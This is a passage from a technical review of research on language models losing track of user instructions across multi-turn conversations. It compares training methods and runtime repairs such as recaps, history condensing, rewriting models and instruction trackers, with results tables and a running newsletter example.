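| Reward for a correct answer (GRPO) | 79.0 | 55.2 |
| Single-turn anchors | 79.4 | 57.6 |
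| Targets for middle and last replies | 78.6 | 66.1 |
| Targets for last replies only | 79.2 | 61.6 |

Training the middle replies added 4.5 points, about a third of the total gain, so most of the benefit came from better last replies. This comparison probably overstates the lead over anchors. Anchors raised the model's score on sharded mathematics from 70.5 to 77.0 here, but from 63.8 to 85.7 when Chen and colleagues tested the same model with their own set-up. The two teams used different training budgets and simulated users.

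Zheng and colleagues also show why cleaner conversations make good targets. They deleted all of the untrained model's earlier replies from each conversation just before it wrote its last one. Its accuracy rose from 16.8% to 54.5% on commands to other software, and from 60.2% to 78.0% on mathematics. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a model's own earlier replies cause part of the loss.

### Learning one simulated user's habits

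A model trained with a simulated user may learn habits that suit only that user. In the training conversations for anchors and for abstention, the next piece of the request arrives whatever the assistant says, so the model gains no more from asking a good question than a vague one. Real users may leave details out unless the assistant asks.

In *CollabLLM*, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It does respond to questions, but simulated users like this tend to be more forthcoming and polite than real people. To test whether the training carried over to real users, Wu and colleagues had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original, and people finished 10.4% faster. The benefits therefore carried over, at least for writing, although some people complained that the trained model asked them to repeat things they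 had already said.

Chen and colleagues tested a change in the user's behaviour more directly. Their training conversations either added facts or corrected them, so they built a test in which the user gives a wrong fact, corrects it immediately, and then moves on to the next fact. Anchors raised Qwen3 4B's score from 61.5 to 86.3, but raised Qwen2.5 7B's only from 54.2 to 60.0. A developer should therefore test with a different simulator from the one used in training, and then with a few real users.

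### Training a model to track instructions

All these methods train models by rewarding good replies or having the models imitate them, and leave the models to work out which instructions are active. Zhang and colleagues instead trained models to track the active instructions, in two separate experiments. Both used 502 tasks that didn't overlap with their 125 test tasks.

In one experiment, a 2-billion-parameter model (the tracker) updated a list of active instructions after each message, and an unchanged 122-billion-parameter model used the list to write the reply. The tracker learned by producing its own lists while a teacher model corrected it. One round of this training raised the pair's average score from 0.266 to 0.445 out of 1. A 122-billion-parameter tracker scored 0.428, but this doesn't reliably show that the small tracker is better, because the paper gives conflicting accounts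 of how the small one was tested. Only the improvement from training is reliable.

In the other experiment, a 35-billion-parameter assistant learned to do the tracking itself. It trained on examples of a teacher's written reasoning explaining how each message changed the active instructions. Its score in conversations with changing instructions rose from 0.296 to 0.461, while its score on complete requests in a single message fell slightly, from 0.745 to 0.718. Training closed a little over a third of the original gap between the two scores.

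Tracking could help the newsletter tool at turn 12, when the gardener raises the word limit but keeps her other rules. Building tracking into the assistant avoids running a second model at every turn, but it requires retraining the assistant and may reduce its accuracy on simple requests. A company that can't retrain its main model could still train a small tracker to work alongside it.

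## Managing the conversation while the assistant is running

A company that can't retrain its model can still change the text the model reads and choose which reply the user sees. Repairs of this kind range from one sentence in the system prompt to a second model that tracks the user's instructions. Most of the evidence comes from requests that users give in pieces or change along the way, not from standing rules such as the gardener's ban on bullet points. To compare repairs, it helps to calculate how much of the loss each one recovers:

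share of gap closed = (repaired score − unaided score) ÷ (single-prompt score − unaided score)

If a model scores 90 with everything in one prompt and 60 in conversation, a repair that raises the conversation score to 70 closes a third of the gap. The studies use different models and tasks, so small differences between these shares mean little.

### Warnings and reminders

The easiest repair is to warn the model. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. The average score on four kinds of sharded request rose from 59.1 to 60.2, which closes about 3% of the gap. The score for programming rose by almost seven points, but the score for commands to other software fell by six.

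Repeating the earlier parts of the request works better, whether at every turn or in one recap at the end. The table shows average scores on the same four tasks.

| How the model receives the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one prompt | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
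| One piece per turn, then a final recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |

Repetition closed 18% of the gap for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4o-mini, while the recap closed 52% and 44%. The recap had an advantage, though, because it told the model that its earlier answers were wrong and gave it another attempt. Software also usually can't identify the user's last message in advance, but it can add a recap before a step that matters, such as emailing the newsletter to 300 members.

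Repetition makes the context grow quickly. If each message adds one piece and the old copies stay, the context holds 465 pieces after 30 turns instead of 30. Software can delete the old copies, but it would still treat every earlier message as current. After the gardener raises her word limit from 150 to 250, a word-for-word repeat contains both limits. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) also warns that when a user moves from one task to another, these methods often make the model answer old requests again.

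A recap can leave out superseded instructions. Tack and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.5 on database queries, restating only the user's current request at each turn. After two switches of task, these recaps raised the score from 65% to 75%, closing two-thirds of the gap to the 80% the model scored when it got everything in one message. But the software that wrote the recaps had also generated the conversation, so it didn't have to work out the user's current request, as a real product would.

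The team also tried adding a sentence after each message that asks the model to list the applicable conditions before answering. Any company could use this reminder. It helped too, though less. It makes replies slightly longer, and it fails when the model lists the wrong conditions.

### Lower randomness

Making the model choose its most probable words adds no cost, but the sharding study showed that it mainly helps with complete requests, where it cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8. For sharded requests, the fairer test keeps the simulated user's randomness at its normal level, since a real user's randomness can't be turned down. In that test, this setting cut GPT-4o's unreliability only from 41.0 to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 50.

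Lower randomness also makes mistakes repeatable. If the most probable reply to "List the jobs for Sunday" contains bullet points, the gardener will get bullet points nearly every time she asks.

### Starting again

When a conversation has gone wrong, Laban and colleagues advise the user to ask the assistant to consolidate everything she has said, then take the result to a new chat. They base this on tests that put all the pieces in one prompt. GPT-4o scored 90.9 in those tests, which would close 94% of the gap, but the pieces it received were complete and correct. In practice, the same assistant that made the mistakes writes the summary, and it may include details it invented earlier, such as a meeting place. The user should read the summary before pasting it. She also loses any drafts she doesn't copy across.

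The user can also return to an earlier point in the conversation. Chickmagalur Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, built software that saves a conversation and lets the user explore a tangent in a separate copy, then return to the saved version. They tested it with an early-2024 version of GPT-4 on 30 programming conversations, each containing three deliberate tangents. Branching reduced the context for the final question from 31 messages to 13, but a judge model's average rating of the answers rose only from 8.46 to 8.67 out of 10. Answers improved in 20 conversations, stayed the same in nine and got worse in one.

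The final answer needed nothing from the tangents, so the test doesn't show what happens when branching leaves out something useful. The method would suit a gardener who asks about greenhouse prices halfway through writing a newsletter. The software also lets users copy chosen messages back into the main conversation, which would help if she wanted to mention one of those prices.

### Removing the assistant's earlier replies

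An assistant's own replies can mislead it, so software might keep the user's messages and remove the replies. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,973 sharded conversations from five models. The researchers replaced every reply but the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model generate the last one again. The average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset of 264 conversations, the score rose by 0.069 with short placeholders and by 0.068 with placeholders as long as the original replies, so the benefit there came from removing what the replies said rather than from shortening the context.

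The team then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done much worse than on the complete request. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of these conversations at least one raised the score. This figure overstates how easy the repair is, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and the model rewrote all the later replies each time, so some attempts would have succeeded by luck. In a control with one model, Qwen3-14B, the replacements helped more on average than rerunning the conversation. But a product would have to try several replacements and grade the results to identify which reply to replace.

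Removing replies also breaks requests that refer to them. In one real conversation that Huang and colleagues examined, a user asked for references and then complained that the second one wasn't working. Without the earlier reply, the context doesn't show which reference that was. Replacing replies with one-sentence summaries, as Huang and colleagues also did, is safer than deleting them. The summaries cut the context to about an eighth of its length, and the model's next replies were about 25% shorter because it repeated itself less.

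If the gardener wants the second paragraph of a notice shortened, a one-sentence summary still wouldn't contain that paragraph. A sensible compromise is to keep the latest reply in full and summarise the older ones, though none of the versions Huang and colleagues compared did exactly this.

### Condensing the history

MT-OSC shortens both sides of the conversation. After every four turns, a second model rewrites them as one brief exchange. Its prompt contains worked examples that show when to keep the user's exact words, when to merge several messages and when to drop an irrelevant one. The second model works while the user carries on, so the short version of turns 1 to 4 is ready by turn 6. A simple rule skips the rewriting when the user has supplied a lot of text and the assistant's replies keep using the same words, which suggests that later turns still need the details.

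In ten-turn conversations, this removed up to 72% of the history. Singh and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in performance across ten tests with Llama 3.3 70B. Scores on four kinds of sharded request rose by between one and six points, but some of that is probably chance, since the score on database queries rose by 2.5 points when the method had removed only about 1% of the history. Two other tests had lower scores, with accuracy at recalling earlier content falling from 94.2% to 92.2% and the average rating for expanding a topic over several turns falling from 8.6 to 7.9 out of 10.

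The method is therefore more useful for saving money and time than for making an assistant follow instructions better. It may help more in cluttered conversations. When the researchers inserted related but irrelevant exchanges, performance with the full history fell by about 8%, and condensing the history raised performance by up to 7 points.

An ordinary request to summarise the conversation did worse than the worked examples, often because the summary omitted important user instructions. The newsletter tool's summary, for example, could list every notice the tool has written but leave out the ban on bullet points. Software that condenses conversation history should store standing instructions separately and keep them unchanged.

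### Rewriting the conversation as one request

Liu and colleagues propose a rewriting model, the Mediator, that automates the fresh start. The assistant sees only the rewritten request. Another model wrote the Mediator's rules by comparing failed conversations with complete versions of the same requests, and needed only five examples for each of four tasks.

| Model | Sharded request | With the Mediator | Complete request |
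|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 60.8 | 81.9 | 94.7 |

The Mediator closed 55% to 62% of the gap for each model. It helped most with commands to other software, where scores rose by 40 to 46 points, and least with mathematics, where they rose by 8 to 13. A plain summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6 to 54.7.

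The Mediator needs an extra model call before each reply, and the assistant can't see anything the Mediator leaves out. Its rule of taking facts only from the user works when the assistant has invented a meeting place, but fails when the gardener writes "use your second version", because the assistant wrote that version. Each test conversation added to one request without changing what the user had already asked for, so the tests don't show whether the Mediator would drop the old word limit after the gardener raised it.

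### Keeping a reply that passes a check

Software can also leave the conversation alone, generate several replies and show the user one that passes a check. If each reply passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n replies passes is:

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the invented example from the section on diagnosis, 52 of 100 replies avoided bullet points. With up to four attempts, the tool would produce at least one such reply about 95% of the time. If it stopped at the first success, it would need fewer than two attempts on average.

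Dong and colleagues found this the most effective of the three approaches they tried for making models reliable across wordings, ahead of further training and predicting failures. It lifted the small Qwen3-4B above Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in their main comparison. Their tests used single prompts with constraints that a program could check, which is the easiest case. Failures also tend to cluster on certain requests, so real gains will be smaller than the formula predicts. If the assistant never manages a particular request, more attempts increase the cost without improving the result.

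The check also has to be accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 97% of good replies and 58% of bad ones, as one did in the labelled sample described earlier, and 80% of the tool's drafts have a warm tone. The first draft that the judge accepts will be warm about 87% of the time, a modest improvement for the extra calls. Any check must also use the instructions currently in force. A program that still checks for 150 words at turn 20 would reject good 220-word pieces.

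### Tracking the active instructions

StateForge, from Zhang and colleagues, keeps a list of what the user currently wants. It works in five steps:

1. After each user message, a tracker model adds, deletes or replaces entries on the list.
2. When the tracker removes an instruction, it also removes any conclusions that the assistant drew from it.
3. The software inserts the list between the earlier conversation and the user's latest message.
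4. The assistant reads all of this and writes a reply.
5. A final check compares the reply with a separate record of format rules and can ask for another attempt.

At turn 12 of the newsletter conversation, the tracker would replace "under 150 words" with "under 250 words" and leave the other rules unchanged. It would also remove the six-crop limit that the assistant had put on the planting calendar to save space. An ordinary summary might keep that limit, because "the calendar has six crops" looks like a settled fact.

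The table compares StateForge with two tools that shorten the history. The conversational scores come from Qwen3.5-122B on 125 tasks at medium difficulty. The last row is the same model's score when it got each final request in one message.

| What the model receives | Average score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, no help | 0.367 | 0% |
| Running summary (Deep Agents) | 0.354 | −3% |
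| Shortened history (OpenHarness) | 0.392 | 6% |
| Full conversation and the tracker's list | 0.467 | 24% |
| Full conversation and the correct list | 0.549 | 44% |
| Complete final request in one message | 0.778 | 100% |

The tracker's gain of 0.100 has a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.171, so it is probably real but could be small. Even a perfect list leaves 56% of the gap, so better tracking can't solve the whole problem while the old instructions and the assistant's earlier replies stay in the context. Combining a tracker with shorter or cleaner replies would be worth testing.

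A correct list closed two-thirds of the gap for GPT-5.5 in the recap test, but less than half in the StateForge test. The two tests differ in their models, tasks and kinds of change, and the timing may matter too. Tack and colleagues restated the current request at every turn, which could also have improved the earlier replies, whereas the models in the StateForge test got the correct list only before their last reply.

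StateForge may not need its structured list. In a second run, the complete system scored 0.428, while a recap with the same number of model calls and the same token budget scored 0.441, a difference well within chance. The benefit seems to come from having an up-to-date statement of the user's request, which a good recap may provide as well as a list does.

The tracker can be much smaller than the assistant, but it can also be too small. In the second run, the score was 0.399 with a 9-billion-parameter tracker, not reliably different from 0.428 with a 122-billion-parameter one. With an untrained 2-billion-parameter tracker, the score was 0.156, far below the 0.367 that the assistant scored alone in the first run, so a wrong list can be worse than none. Training can improve a small tracker considerably.

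These results also help explain why summarising the history barely helped in the tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. A summary can record that the gardener said Saturday and later Sunday, and still leave the assistant to decide which day to print. Huang and colleagues had better results with summaries, but they summarised only the assistant's replies and kept the user's messages in full.

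### Matching repairs to failures

Most of these repairs depend on the assistant being able to follow the instruction when everything is in one prompt. If even then it succeeds only some of the time, the best option is to generate several replies and check them. For other failures, it makes sense to try the cheapest suitable repair first and rerun the failed conversations before paying for a second model.

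| Repair | Failure it suits | Main cost | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the system prompt | The assistant guesses when it should ask | One sentence | It asks needless questions |
| Repeating earlier requests | It misses details spread over several turns | A longer context | Old instructions come back |
| Recap before an important reply | It misses a detail or a change | A longer prompt | The recap is wrong or comes too late |
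| Lower randomness | It slips occasionally on complete requests | None | It makes the same mistake every time |
| Fresh start with a consolidated request | The conversation has gone badly wrong | The user's time | The new request includes the assistant's inventions |
| Branching from a saved point | A tangent distracts it | Some effort from the user | The saved version lacks something useful |
| Removing or summarising its replies | It copies its own errors or layout | Little or none | The user refers to text that has gone |
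| Condensing the history | The conversation is long or cluttered | Model calls in the background | A standing instruction disappears |
| Rewriting messages with a Mediator | The request arrives in fragments | A model call before each reply | The assistant can't see what the rewrite omits |
| Sampling and checking | It breaks a checkable rule some of the time | Several replies for each one shown | No attempt passes, or the check accepts a bad one |
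| Tracking active instructions | The user changes or withdraws instructions | A model call after each message | A wrong list misleads the assistant |
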